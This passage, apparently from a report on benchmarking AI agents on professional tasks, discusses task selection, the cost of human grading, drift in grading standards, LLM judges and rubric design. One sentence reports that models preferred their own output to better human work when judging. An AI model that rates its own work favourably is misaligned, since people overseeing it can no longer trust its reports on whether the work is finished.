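Human grading doesn't remove the bias. Mazeika and colleagues started with 64 categories of freelance work and ruled out 21, for example because the work was physical, took a long time to show results, or was hard to examine in their web-based viewer. This excluded search-engine optimisation and server programming. They also left out projects that required interacting with people, although much real freelance work involves discussing drafts with the client. The final set covers 23 categories.

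A benchmark can also be selective about industries. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. Their own benchmark concentrates on fields where they expect the most capable models to be worth their price, such as chip design and finance. The two approaches measure different things, and neither solves the problem of tasks within a field that are hard to grade.

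The evidence partly separates these explanations. The choice of tasks can't account for METR's gap, because METR compared two verdicts on the same patches. It could account for much of the difference between Epoch AI's index and its work tasks, but the instructions and graders also differed. Hong and colleagues observed that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. That is consistent with the choice of tasks explaining the difference but doesn't settle it.

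Agents can improve even where a program can't check their work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge every deliverable, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. Some skills clearly carry over from work that a program can check, though the benchmark's results alone don't show which ones.

### The cost of asking people

GDPval involved hundreds of experts and probably cost millions of dollars, by Epoch AI's estimate. Much of that spending is one-off, since many tests can reuse the tasks and the professionals' deliverables. But someone has to judge each new deliverable, which makes measuring consistency especially laborious. Eight attempts at each of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index would require 1,920 judgments, or 960 hours of work at half an hour each.

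Judges also disagree, and an evaluator can't always tell whether one of them is mistaken. Two maintainers may reasonably disagree about how much a patch should change. The evaluator should therefore publish the judges' agreement rate along with the acceptance rate, so that readers can allow for chance.

The standard can also change over time. METR points out that open-source maintainers may demand more or less as agents write more of the code. If evaluators became stricter between two tests, an improved agent might appear not to have improved. To check for this, whoever runs the tests can mix some old deliverables into each new batch without labelling them. A change in the acceptance rate for the old work means the standard has changed.

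An LLM judge would be much cheaper, but it makes its own errors, which are hard to detect in this kind of work. In the November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which makes an agent a poor choice to decide whether its work is finished. Mazeika and colleagues used only human evaluators because they thought automated systems couldn't evaluate such varied files, though models have improved a great deal since then.

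### What rubrics recover and what they lose

A rubric is a list of requirements that a grader checks one by one. It replaces a vague question ("Is this report good?") with narrower ones ("Does it give the source of each figure?") that different people are more likely to answer the same way. It also shows a developer what to fix. Like other partial scores, it can distinguish between agents that never fully succeed, as it did with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's tasks.

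Hong and colleagues warn, however, that a total score of 65% doesn't mean 65% of the work is done, because the points may come from the easier requirements. For example, agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Similarly, a sales report that meets nine of ten requirements but gives the wrong sales total would score 90%, even though the manager couldn't use it.

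The evaluator can require the correct total only if someone thought of it when writing the rubric. Few people would have added "doesn't mistake a fault in its own set-up for a discovery" before seeing GPT-6 Astra make that mistake. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics and found that a deliverable could satisfy the listed requirements and still fall below a professional standard, especially in design. They switched to a single overall verdict with a written justification.

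METR's review form combines the two approaches. The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch and gave a main reason for any rejection. They also estimated how close the patch was to being acceptable, and recorded how long the review took and how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves. The success rate is based on the accept-or-reject decisions, and the other answers help explain it.

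An evaluator with a rubric can ask reviewers for their overall decision first, before the list of requirements influences it. If a reviewer rejects a report that meets every requirement, the rubric is probably missing one. If the reviewer would use a report that fails two requirements, those two may not be necessary. The evaluator can then revise the rubric and regrade the stored deliverables, as long as all agents being compared, including earlier ones, are graded with the same version.
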